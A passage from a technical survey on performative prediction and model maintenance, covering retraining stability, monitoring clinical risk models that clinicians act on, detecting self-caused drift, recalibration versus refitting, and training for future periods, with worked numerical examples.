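θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data that results from its own deployment returns the same model, because no alternative does better on that data. It is *performatively optimal* if no alternative has a lower performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that would result from deploying that model.

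In a hypothetical loan market with the same arithmetic as one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, half the applicants belong to a riskier group, in which 70% would default if the bank's score had no effect. Each percentage point of the score above 50% adds 0.2 points to the group's default rate, so a score of 70% raises the rate to 74%. Repeated retraining raises the score to 74%, then to 74.8%, until it settles at 75%, where it matches the default rate. In the other half, 30% would default if the score had no effect, and scores below 50% lower the default rate in the same proportion, so the score settles at 25%.

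That model is stable but not optimal. The optimal model gives the riskier group a score of 83%, although only 77% of them then default. Its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model, because the exaggerated score makes defaults easier to predict. It is optimal only in the sense that it minimises the chosen loss, and the bank gets that lower loss by pushing more of the riskier group into default.

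### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

- **ε (sensitivity)** limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that cases would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- **γ (strong convexity)** is the minimum curvature of the loss. When it is high, the loss rises steeply away from the best model, so a small change in the data moves the best model only slightly.
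- **β (smoothness)** limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds bring a model about a thousand times closer to the stable one. If any one of the three assumptions does not hold, retraining can fail to converge. With strong convexity, the stable and optimal models are also at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. When feedback is weak, an operator who keeps retraining will therefore end up near the optimal model.

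The hospital violates the condition. Lowering a score from 30.1% to 29.9% doubles the patient's risk, so no finite ε can describe the response. No score is stable either, because any score above 30% leads to a complication rate of 20% and any other score leads to 40%. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

Their framework also assumes that using the same model at two different times would produce the same data. A new virus or a change in routine care breaks that assumption.

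### Treating the prediction as an input

An operator can try to learn how scores affect outcomes, and so work out what a new model would do before releasing it. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, propose training a second model on each person's inputs, the score that person received and the eventual outcome. It estimates

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

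the expected outcome for someone with inputs x if the system were to give that person the score ŷ. In the hospital, a correct estimate would show that a score of 20% leads to complications in 40% of patients.

Ignoring the score's effect on the outcome adds error once the model changes. Suppose the outcome equals some function of the inputs plus α times the score. A model that was fitted under the old scores and ignores this effect has extra squared error under the new scores, equal to α² times the average squared difference between the two sets of scores.

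The difficulty is that a frozen model always gives the same score to the same inputs. Every patient in the hospital's group scored 40% and received treatment, so the records can't show whether the 20% complication rate comes from the patients' own characteristics or from the response to their scores. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect can't be identified from such data without further assumptions, and describe three kinds of variation that can help:

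- **Randomness.** If the system adds random noise to its scores, similar people receive different ones. The noise must be wide enough to cover the scores that the new model would give.
- **A score more complex than the outcome's direct causes.** If risk rises in a straight line with age but the score follows a curve, any matching curve in the outcomes must come from the score. This fails if age itself has a curved effect.
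- **Discrete predictions.** If the system only flags patients or leaves them unflagged, those just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike but get different treatment. Any jump in outcomes at the threshold is then the effect of the flag.

The last method would work near the hospital's threshold. Patients who score just under 30% have complications about 30% of the time, and those who score just over it about 15% of the time, a difference of 15 percentage points. But to apply this result to everyone, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the effect of the prediction adds to the effect of the inputs. That assumption fails here because the treatment halves the risk instead of subtracting a constant. Treated patients who scored 40% have complications 20% of the time, so adding 15 points gives an untreated risk of 35%, but their true untreated risk is 40%.

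They tested the approach on American census data with simulated effects of the predictions. Including scores as an input made forecasts for a new model worse when the scores had none of the three kinds of variation, but any one of the three was enough to make the forecasts robust to the change of model. They recommend the method for small, gradual updates because its conclusions become less reliable as new scores move further from past ones. The method also assumes that scores don't affect who arrives and that one person's score doesn't affect what happens to others. It can be used only if the operator has stored the old predictions.

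Deliberate randomness may be unacceptable. A lender, for example, would have to set interest rates partly by chance, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say the rules for lending institutions don't currently permit.

### Monitoring a model that clinicians act on

A hospital that keeps its model still needs to know whether the model is getting worse. TREWS, a sepsis alert system, estimates the risk of septic shock under standard care, and its alerts led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner and more often. The outcomes of patients who received early antibiotics don't show what would have happened to them under standard care. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) ask when it is enough to monitor only the patients who received standard care.

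Those patients mostly have low scores, so overall measures such as AUROC are biased. Feng and colleagues instead monitor outcomes at each score, for example whether about 20% of untreated patients with a score of 20% have the predicted complication. This is valid if the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment among patients with the same score and other recorded information.

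It can also be valid if clinicians use information missing from the record, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose they treat the sicker patients, so that only 15% of untreated patients with a score of 20% have a complication. If everyone's untreated risk then rises by 10 points, the observed rate goes from 15% to 25%. Both rates are too low, but the rise is correct. If clinicians start relying more on the unrecorded information just as the model deteriorates, the untreated group will look healthier, which hides part of the change. In a simulation of this worst case, the test's power to detect the change fell by 30%.

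Too much trust in a model can also hide its decline. Feng and colleagues simulated clinicians who treated nearly everyone with a score above 50% and almost nobody below it. A change in risk took much longer to detect when it was concentrated among high-risk patients, because few of them remained untreated. In the hospital with the 30% threshold, every patient who scores 40% is treated, so the hospital can't use this method to check that score.

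Retraining can delay alarms too. After a large simulated change, the median alarm came 80 observations later for a continually retrained model than for a frozen one. After a smaller change, the alarm sounded in fewer than half the runs, often because retraining had already repaired the model. On real surgical data, a frozen model that predicted nausea and vomiting after operations triggered an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a retrained version stayed calibrated. The method requires separate data for retraining and monitoring. In one simulation, retraining used only patients who had received standard care, which avoids the treatment loop if enough such patients remain at every level of risk.

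The choice of measure affects how quickly an alarm sounds and what it means. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) consider a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. The clinician sees the score and decides whether to schedule a follow-up appointment. The model's positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who return, and its negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who don't. If follow-up prevents some returns and goes mainly to flagged patients, the observed positive predictive value is lower than it would be without follow-up.

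The researchers therefore define both values causally. They ask what share of flagged patients would return under one specified course of care, such as discharge without follow-up, regardless of what each patient actually received. They then compare three things a hospital could monitor: the average predictive values, the same values within chosen subgroups, and whether the model's probabilities are too extreme for any group of patients.

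A hospital can collect data for these measures in two ways. In an observational design, clinicians decide freely who gets follow-up, and analysts estimate how likely each patient was to get it. In an interventional design, the hospital assigns follow-up at random, with known probabilities that can still favour the course the model recommends.

Both designs rely on weighting to estimate the predictive values. Suppose the model flags 50 frail patients and 50 stronger ones. Without follow-up, 60% of the frail patients and 20% of the stronger ones would return, so the model's actual positive predictive value is 40%. Clinicians arrange follow-up for 90% of the frail patients and half of the stronger ones, leaving 5 frail patients and 25 stronger ones without it. Eight of those 30 return, or 27%. Counting each of the 5 frail patients ten times and each of the 25 stronger ones twice restores the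 original mix and gives 40%. But that estimate depends heavily on five people, and if clinicians arranged follow-up for every frail patient, no weighting could recover the 40% figure.

| What the hospital monitors | Requirements if clinicians decide freely | Requirements if the hospital randomises |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Some chance of either course for every patient; no unrecorded reasons for follow-up; a preliminary study of clinicians' decisions | Some chance of either course for every patient |
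| Predictive values in subgroups | The same, plus chosen subgroups and a threshold for each | The same, plus chosen subgroups and a threshold for each |
| Overconfident probabilities | No unrecorded reasons for follow-up | No further causal assumptions |

Feng and colleagues compared these options in twelve simulated scenarios, each with a sudden rise in risk. Of the methods that corrected for treatment, checking for overconfident probabilities was consistently the most powerful, and it worked about equally well with or without randomisation. Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected patients who received follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected those who didn't, because clinicians who decided freely left more patients without follow-up.

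An uncorrected monitor detected the change fastest when risk rose for every patient, partly because the observed positive predictive value had already dropped when the model came into use. In other scenarios it was among the slowest. Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for overconfidence while clinicians decide freely is a reasonable choice for this model, but the model may need recalibrating first because the check also reacts to errors the model had from the start.

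None of these measures shows whether using the model benefits patients. That requires a different trial, one that compares care with and without the model.

### Separating self-caused drift from outside drift

The hospital's records offer some evidence about whether its own treatment explains the model's error. If it does, about 25% of patients with a score of 25% should still have complications, because they receive no extra treatment. If better routine care has lowered everyone's risk, their complication rate will have fallen too. The comparison isn't conclusive, because an outside change might affect only high-risk patients.

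An experiment gives stronger evidence. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, describe a test called CheckerBoard that temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern:

1. Divide the range of an input into regions and give every case in a region the same predicted class, whatever the model would have said.
2. After a set number of cases, swap the classes between regions, and keep swapping at regular intervals.
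3. Measure how the density of cases changes within each interval, and compare the changes under correct and incorrect predictions.

If predictions attract or repel similar cases, the density should change with the swaps, but there is no reason to expect drift from outside to do so. In simulations with 100,000 cases, longer intervals between swaps made detection more likely because the feedback had more time to build up. When predictions had no effect, the test raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, despite a significance threshold of 1%. The researchers describe this as promising, but the false-alarm rate is too high for an operator to rely on a single positive result.

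The test also requires deliberately arbitrary predictions. An operator can limit these to a fraction of cases, but this weakens detection. The test detects changes in which cases arrive, so it suits spam filtering or recommendations better than a hospital score that mainly affects what happens to patients afterwards.

Under stronger assumptions, ordinary retraining can reveal the strength of the feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a video platform that shows a video more prominently if its model predicts a long watch time. The actual average watch time is

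s + βf,

where f is the prediction, β is the strength of the feedback and s is the part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality. Suppose two rounds of retraining change the prediction from 10 minutes to 14 and then to 16. The second change is half the first, so β is 0.5. It follows that s is 9 minutes (14 − 0.5 × 10) and that the prediction will settle at 18 minutes (9/0.5). The platform can move straight to that value without further rounds.

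This works only if nothing else changes. If the video also became more popular and s rose by one minute before the second update, the sequence would be 10, 14, 17. The same calculation would give a β of 0.75 and a final prediction of 26 minutes instead of the correct 20. Hardt acknowledges that if the environment also drifts, comparing successive updates can't isolate the feedback without further assumptions about the drift.

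### Accurate and stable predictions can be undesirable

No single score at the hospital matches the outcome it leads to. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this kind of problem made accurate economic forecasts impossible in general. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that calibrated forecasts can exist even when they influence events, but didn't show how to find them efficiently.

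Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that if predictions affect outcomes but not inputs, an efficient algorithm that can randomise can always find calibrated predictions. This holds even if outcomes change abruptly when a prediction crosses a threshold. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observed cases.

In the hospital, such a predictor could give half the patients a score of exactly 30% and the other half a score just above it. If the first group goes untreated and 40% have complications, while the second is treated and 20% do, the overall rate is 30%, as the scores predict. A test that distinguished the two nearly identical scores would show that both are wrong, but Perdomo's guarantee covers only tests that change smoothly with the score.

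These predictions are accurate on average, yet they leave half the patients untreated. Perdomo's example shows that calibrated predictions can even have the worst possible performative risk. In it, an event's probability is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast, so the event has a 1% chance if the forecast is 0% and a 99% chance if it is 100%. A forecaster who mixes predictions close to 50% will be almost perfectly calibrated but have a squared error of about 0.25. Always forecasting 0%, or always 100%, would cut the error to 0.01 by making the outcome nearly certain.

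Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, extend the result to predictions that alter inputs as well as outcomes. They consider *no-regret* algorithms, whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If an operator runs such an algorithm and then picks at random among the models it produced, the resulting mixture of models is close to stable, no matter how people respond to the predictions.

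Earlier guarantees did not cover threshold-based decisions, which are common. Farina and Perdomo cite Wisconsin public schools, which give extra support to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. They also cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model under strong feedback can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, a difficulty that mixtures of models avoid.

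One no-regret method is to retrain on all past outcomes instead of only the latest. The hospital's scores would then run 40%, 20%, 30%, 33%, 30%, 32%, 30%, 31%, and so on. The large swings disappear, but the score still crosses the threshold every second round.

| Approach | Rounds or patients with treatment | Patients with a complication | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the score at 40% | All | 20% | 0.20 |
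| Retrain on the latest outcomes | Half | 30% | 0.24 |
| Use the stable mixture near 30% | Half | 30% | 0.21 |
| Set the score just above 30% | All | 20% | 0.17 |

The last row has the lowest achievable squared error, but its score is wrong for both treated and untreated patients. The score happens to protect patients because it keeps them above the threshold. A hospital would do better to keep the 40% score, label it as the risk without treatment, and judge the treatment separately. If the hospital instead retrained the model until the scores looked right, it would end up with the stable mixture, in which half the patients go without a treatment that works.

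### What retraining learns under strong feedback

The original convergence theorem covers only weak feedback, but a recommender system may influence most of what its users click on. Hardt shows that retraining can still recover information about quality, as long as part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model.

Suppose two videos have independent parts, s, of 3 minutes and 1 minute, and the feedback strength is 0.9. The platform starts by predicting 10 minutes for the better video and 20 for the worse one. After one round the predictions are 12 and 19, and after four rounds the better video has the higher prediction. The predictions eventually settle at 30 and 10 minutes, which is the right order and the right ratio, although most of the watch time comes from the platform's own promotion.

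If β is greater than 1, these predictions grow without limit. Hardt's remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large predictions. With a penalty of strength δ, each update becomes

fₜ₊₁ = (s + βfₜ)/(1 + δ),

which converges if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. A large enough penalty can therefore control any fixed amount of feedback. Another remedy is to rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round, which works for any positive β in this model, though more slowly as the feedback gets stronger.

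Both remedies recover the relative values of s, not its absolute level. That may be enough for ranking videos, but a hospital that treats patients above a 30% risk needs the absolute level. Even the ranking can be wrong if feedback differs between items. A video with an s of 2 minutes and a β of 0.8 settles at 10 minutes, while a better one with an s of 3 minutes and a β of 0.5 settles at 6. Hardt's basic model assumes that the response is proportional to the prediction, so it doesn't cover the hospital, whose response changes at a threshold.

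### Language models trained on generated text

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote. Let P* be the probabilities of the next word in a fixed source of real text, and Pₜ the model's probabilities after round t. If a share λ of the new training data comes from the latest model and the rest is real, then

Pₜ₊₁ − P* = λ(Pₜ − P*).

Suppose a word follows a certain phrase 60% of the time in real text, but the model gives it a probability of 40%. If a tenth of each new training set is real text, the 20-point error shrinks to 18 points after one round and to less than 2 points after 22. The error still shrinks towards zero if the share of real text declines over time, provided the shares for all rounds add up to infinity. A share of 1/t in round t meets this condition, but a share of 1/t² declines too quickly.

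Progress is much slower if developers keep all the old data, including the text that earlier models generated. If each round adds r units of real text and g units of generated text, the error after t rounds eventually falls in proportion to t^(−r/(r + g)). Cutting the error tenfold then takes about 100 times as many rounds if half of the added text is real, and about 10 billion times as many if only a tenth is.

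These results assume unlimited data and a model that fits the data perfectly. Under those assumptions, a model trained only on its own output never changes. In practice, earlier studies that Hardt cites found that repeated training on generated text can make rare outputs disappear, because a finite sample may not include them. The theory therefore explains how real text corrects an existing error, but it leaves out a major way new errors arise.

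It also requires a source that the model doesn't influence. If people use the model to write some of the supposedly real text, less of the data is independent than it appears. A chatbot trained on its users' approval may also change what those users approve of.

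## Recalibrating from observed outcomes

The corrections for changed class frequencies relied on a model's outputs. An operator who also knows the outcomes of recent cases can compare them with the predicted risks and adjust the scores until the two agree. This works best when the predictions barely influence the outcomes.

Models need such adjustments because their predicted risks tend to drift away from observed frequencies, a problem called *calibration drift*. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of EuroSCORE, a 1999 model of patients' risk from heart surgery. Patients' outcomes improved quickly and the model was soon out of date, but its successor did not appear until 2012. A model can also be out of date when it is released. If an outcome becomes steadily more common during five years of data collection,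 the model's predictions will match the middle of that period and be too low by the end.

### From a shifted intercept to a full refit

These updates work with log-odds. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and the natural logarithm of the odds is its log-odds, or logit. A risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and a logit of about −2.2. Recalibration replaces each predicted risk p with a new one, p′:

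logit(p′) = a + b·logit(p).

The intercept, a, moves every patient's log-odds by the same amount, which corrects scores that are too high or too low overall. The slope, b, corrects their spread. A slope below 1 pulls high and low risks towards the middle to correct overconfidence, and a slope above 1 pushes them apart. The scores don't change if a is 0 and b is 1.

Larger updates change the model itself. In a logistic regression, the logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights are called coefficients.

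| Update | What the operator estimates | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | a, with b fixed at 1 | Risks that are too high or too low overall |
| Intercept and slope | a and b | Also risks that are too extreme or too cautious |
| Partial revision | Some of the coefficients | Inputs whose link with the outcome has changed |
| Refit | All of the coefficients | Many changed links at once |

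*External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* shows the separate effects of updating the intercept and the slope in a model of lung inflammation after radiotherapy. Updating the intercept cut the average error from 1.8 on the log-odds scale to almost zero, but the spread of the predictions was still wrong until the researchers also updated the slope. As expected with two classes, neither update improved discrimination.

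With three or more classes, recalibration can change how cases rank by risk, as Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017) found in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*. Their model predicts whether a pregnancy that doctors can't locate by ultrasound has failed, is in the womb or is outside it (ectopic). Suppose one woman has a 20% risk of an ectopic pregnancy and an 80% chance of a failed one, while another has a 22% risk of an ectopic pregnancy and a 78% chance of one in the womb. If an update halves the weight on failed pregnancies, the first woman's ectopic risk rises to 33%, above the second woman's, which stays at 22%.

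### An intercept update worked through

Kawasaki disease inflames children's blood vessels and can cause bulges, called aneurysms, in the heart's arteries. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, trained a model to predict medium and giant aneurysms at a hospital in Suzhou, where 2.4% of patients had one. They then tested it at a hospital in Fuzhou, where 9.7% did.

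Suppose a model is well calibrated in Suzhou and moves to Fuzhou. The log-odds of 2.4% are −3.71 and those of 9.7% are −2.23, so the intercept should rise by about 1.47. A predicted risk of 10% then becomes about 33%.

This has the same form as the label-shift correction for two classes, which multiplies the odds by w₁/w₀, the ratio for illness divided by the ratio for health. That is the same as setting a to ln(w₁/w₀) and b to 1. But here the new frequency comes from observed outcomes.

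The figure of 1.47 is an approximation based only on the two incidences. A full intercept update uses each patient's prediction and outcome to find the value of a that makes the average prediction equal the observed rate. The two methods agree if the model was calibrated to begin with and the only change is label shift.

The real Kawasaki model didn't meet the first condition. To help it learn a rare outcome, the researchers had resampled the training data until 49% of cases had aneurysms. Its raw predictions in Fuzhou averaged about 46%, so the actual update lowered them. This corrected the average and left the AUROC at 0.69. The slope was still about 0.7, and the model overestimated risks above 20%. A slope correction of 0.7 that kept the average risk unchanged would lower a prediction of 33% to about 24% and raise one of 3% to about 4%. But with only 43 aneurysms, the 95% confidence interval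 for the slope ran from 0.35 to 1.09, so it isn't clear that the slope needed correcting.

*A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) reports three cases that show how much the shortcut can differ from the full update.

| Model | Outcome rate, old and new | Shift implied by the two rates | Shift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing prostate cancer | 20%, 49% | 1.35 | 2.58 |
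| Death after brain injury | 24%, 34% | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| Serious infection in feverish children | 12.7%, 11.0% | −0.16 | −0.18 |

The brain-injury model needed no shift because its inputs already accounted for the higher death rate. Raising the intercept would have counted the same change twice.

The shortcut can even move scores in the wrong direction. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) fitted a score to a 2015 survey of American school students and applied it unchanged to four later surveys. The score uses 14 answers, none of them about suicide, to estimate the probability that a student has attempted suicide in the past year. Reported attempts rose from 8.6% of students in 2015 to 8.9% in 2019 and 9.5% in 2023, so the shortcut would have raised the scores. But the scores were already too high in 2019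 and 2023, because changes in the 14 answers had raised the predicted risk by more than attempts had risen.

### Recalibration compared with refitting

Refitting a model can fix everything that recalibration can and more, but it needs more data. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested this on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted it to American patients from 2007 to 2009, then simulated quarterly updates from 2010 to 2015, each time updating the model on one quarter's patients and testing it on the next quarter's. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths.

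| Strategy | Quantities estimated | Brier score | AUROC | Remaining slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Update intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Update intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

A lower Brier score is better, and the ideal slope is 1. Refitting did not improve the Brier score compared with leaving the model alone, and it made the ranking worse. With 60 deaths and 15 quantities to estimate, the model fitted noise in each quarter's data. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had a large rise in creatinine, one of the model's inputs, so those quarters provided no information about its effect. When each update used eight quarters of data, refitting matched recalibration on the Brier score but still had a slightly lower AUROC. None of the strategies made this a good model, since its AUROC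 never rose much above 0.6.

Ma and colleagues varied the sample size, drawing between 250 and 4,000 students from each later survey. They updated the score on each sample and tested it on students from other sampling areas, repeating this 50 times. A sample of 250 typically contained only 19 to 27 students who had attempted suicide. At that size, in all 50 repetitions for every survey, the intercept update had a better Brier score and AUROC than refitting. Refitting lowered the median AUROC by about 0.04 compared with leaving the score unchanged.

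With 1,000 students, updating only the intercept met the team's standard for close calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions. Updating the slope as well met it in 66% to 84%, and refitting met it in 22% to 70%. The original slope was already almost exactly 1, so re-estimating it only added noise.

These results favour recalibration partly because the suicide score still ranked students about as well as in 2015, with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.86 throughout, so a refit had little to improve. A new treatment is harder to correct for. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a risk of 20%, and half of them then start a treatment that lowers their risk to 10%. An intercept update would give everyone about 15%, which is too high for the treated patients and too low for the others, whose original score was right.

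Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, simulated the arrival of a treatment that the original model didn't have as an input. In one version, the unchanged model then predicted 1.8 to 3.3 times as many events as occurred. Quarterly intercept updates reduced this to about 1.3 or 1.4 times, while quarterly refits that included the treatment removed nearly all of the error.

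A refit isn't always possible so early. In a variant where patients with a second illness could also get the treatment, some combinations of patients and events were so rare that the researchers could refit the model in only 5% of the simulated datasets at first, and in 32% two quarters later. Bayesian updating did better in this variant. It starts from the old coefficients and moves them only as far as the new data justify, so inputs with little new evidence keep roughly their old weights. But it depends on sensible starting values. When the team applied it to real COVID-19 records, the C-index (the equivalent of AUROC for survival times) was 0.76 after the first update, compared with 0.92 for the original model. They attribute this mainly to how they had set the starting values.

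### Updates that make a good model worse

Tanner and colleagues also simulated a population in which nothing changed and the event rate stayed at 5% a year. Every updating method left the model less well calibrated than leaving it alone. Ma and colleagues found something similar in the 2021 survey, where the original score was already well calibrated and small-sample updates mainly added variability.

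The standard error of a, which measures this chance error, is at least 1/√d, where d is the number of people in the sample who had the outcome. It is at least 0.20 with 25 such people and 0.07 with 200. If the true error in the intercept is only 0.1, an update based on 25 outcomes will usually make the intercept less accurate.

More data don't help if they come from an unrepresentative period. Tanner and colleagues recalibrated a model of death from COVID-19 on British records from August to October 2020 and tested it on the following three months, which included the winter wave. The recalibrated model's intercept error was 3.16, so about 24 times as many people died as it predicted. The original model, fitted to the first wave, had an error of 0.56, or about 1.8 times as many deaths as predicted. Refitted and Bayesian versions had almost no error that winter, probably because they could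 also use regional infection rates.

The same problem occurs in online advertising, with much larger samples. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, recalibrated models that predict clicks on adverts, using the last six hours of data before each test period. Each sample contained at least 620,000 views, so chance error was tiny, yet recalibration increased the calibration error in 14 to 17 of 48 applications. In one case, a model had underestimated the click rate by 0.7 percentage points in the evening but overestimated it by 0.3 points the next day, so a correction based on the evening raised predictions that were already too high.

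With six hours of data, between 13 and 17 of 36 updates were harmful. Using 12 hours cut that to between 3 and 5, but using 24 hours raised it again. A sample no larger than one hour's data, spread over 12 hours, kept 88% of the benefit, so the range of hours covered mattered, not just the number of views. Liu used one ten-day log from 2014, so the best window may well differ elsewhere.

Testing an update on the data used to choose it can also mislead an operator. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined the common rule of trying several candidate models and accepting the best one if it beats the current model on validation data. Across five collections of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model on data held out from the start. Among updates with apparent gains of half a percentage point or less, the share was 38% to 64%.

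Sunaryono reduced the overall share to 1.7% or less by testing each candidate on data not used to choose it, and accepting it only if the plausible lower limit of the gain exceeded a set margin. The Kawasaki study's recalibration in Fuzhou has a related weakness, because the researchers fitted the intercept and measured the result on the same patients. The average prediction was therefore bound to match the observed rate.

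### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

Vergouwe and colleagues propose *closed testing* as a way to choose between these updates. It uses likelihood-ratio tests, which check whether a more complex model fits the outcomes better than its extra coefficients would by chance. At a chosen significance level, usually 5%, the operator works through three comparisons:

1. Compare a full refit with the original model. If the refit isn't significantly better, keep the original.
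2. Otherwise, compare the refit with an intercept update. If the refit isn't significantly better, update only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare the refit with an update of both intercept and slope. If the refit isn't significantly better, use that update, and if it is, refit the model.

The order limits the overall rate of false alarms and prevents unnecessary refits. In the prostate cancer example, the refit was significantly better than the original model (p < 0.001) but not significantly better than the intercept update (p = 0.40), so the procedure chose the intercept update. An operator who made only the first comparison would have refitted all the coefficients on 278 men. Vergouwe and colleagues estimate that the refitted model's slope among new patients would have been 0.86, a sign of overfitting.

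The procedure needs a random, representative sample with enough outcomes. In simulations where no update was needed, it still recommended one 7% or 8% of the time with five outcomes per coefficient, and 5% or 6% with 20. Small samples also make it easy to miss a real change. In the lung-transplant study, closed testing on a single quarter's patients recommended no update in 12 of the 24 quarters and a full refit in five. The resulting AUROC was 0.575, worse than never updating, and the Brier score was 0.116, worse than recalibrating every time.

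Closed testing also doesn't check whether a gain is large enough to matter. It selected a refit for both the brain-injury model and the childhood-infection model, but each refit raised the AUROC by only 0.01. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* makes the same criticism of update-selection methods in general, and adds that they don't check whether the chosen update restores enough of the lost performance.

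### What recalibration can hide

Suppose a hospital's model gives 200 patients a 40% risk of becoming ill, and 80 of them do. It gives another 800 patients a risk of 2.5%, and 20 of them become ill. The model is calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.83. If staff act on risks above 30%, they will reach 80 of the 100 patients who become ill.

Then a software fault attaches each patient's laboratory results to someone else's record. If the results are the model's only inputs, patients' scores are no longer related to their own risk. The average score and the illness rate are both still 10%, so checking the average would not reveal the fault, and updating the intercept would change nothing.

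Because illness is equally common at every score, updating both the intercept and the slope would set b to about 0 and a to the log-odds of 10%, giving everyone a risk of 10%. These predictions are perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the patients with a score of 10% become ill. But the AUROC is 0.5, nobody's score exceeds 30%, and staff reach none of the 100 patients. The slope of 0 would also keep giving everyone 10% after the hospital repaired the data feed.

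An operator therefore has to monitor discrimination separately. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift (2026)* tracks it alongside calibration. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, cite the argument that poor discrimination is worse than poor calibration because recalibration can repair the latter. A fitted slope far below 1 is another warning, and a reason to inspect the inputs before applying the correction.

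AUROC can also drop when the model has no fault. Binuya and colleagues note that discrimination measures fall when patients become more alike. If the hospital sent all its lowest-risk patients elsewhere, the remaining ones would be harder to rank, even if every predicted risk were still correct.

### Late and missing outcomes

All of these updates depend on outcomes that may arrive late. In the lung-transplant study, the researchers updated the model on patients from one quarter and tested it on patients from the next, but the outcome was one-year survival. A hospital couldn't have updated the model on that schedule, because it wouldn't yet have known who had survived. The results show how the methods compare when recent outcomes are available, but a real update would probably have to rely on older data.

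Using unfinished cases without adjustment creates a different error. Suppose 12% of patients have a complication within a year, at a steady rate, and a hospital recalibrates on everyone admitted during the past year. On average it has followed them for only six months, so it has seen complications in about 6%. If it counts everyone else as free of complications, it will roughly halve every patient's predicted odds of a complication. Survival models avoid this by accounting for how long the hospital has followed each patient.

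Some outcomes are never recorded. In the 2017 school survey, 28% of the sampled students had no recorded answer about suicide attempts. Among those who answered, the rate was 7.4%, and the score overestimated the risk. Suppose the rate among the others was 12%, which would make the overall rate about 8.7%. If both groups had similar scores, most of the apparent overestimate would disappear, and an intercept update based on the recorded answers would have lowered the scores too far. By 2023 only 4% of answers were missing, so part of the apparent change between surveys may be due to differences in who answered.

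Hospitals often create this problem by testing mainly the patients a model flags. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. The hospital tests all 100 and finds 60 ill, then tests a random 90 of the other 900 and finds 9 ill. Pooling the results gives an illness rate of 36% (69/190), and recalibrating to that rate would make the scores far too high. Weighting the two groups by their size gives the right rate, 15% (150/1,000), but the hospital can do this only if it recorded how it chose whom to test.

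## Forecasting change and planning updates in advance

The corrections described so far all begin after the world has changed, and many also require known outcomes. But operators can anticipate some changes, such as the return of influenza each winter or a drift over years in the style of photographs or news headlines. They can then train a model for the expected change, or at least decide when to update and get permission in advance.

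### Training for a period that hasn't happened yet

*Temporal domain generalisation* means training a model on data from successive past periods so that it works in a later period that has no data yet. Suppose a lender refits a model that predicts loan defaults every year, and the best weight on income has gone from 0.50 to 0.45 to 0.40. For next year, the lender could keep 0.40 or continue the trend and use 0.35.

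Bai, Ling and Zhao (2022), in *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks*, extend this idea to all the weights of a neural network. Their method, DRAIN, generates the weights of the prediction network with a second, recurrent network, which carries a memory from each period to the next.

1. Divide the training data into periods, from oldest to newest.
2. For the first period, the recurrent network produces a compact hidden state, and a decoder expands it into a full set of weights for the predictor.
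3. Run the predictor on that period's labelled cases and measure its loss. Adjust the weight-generating machinery to reduce the loss.
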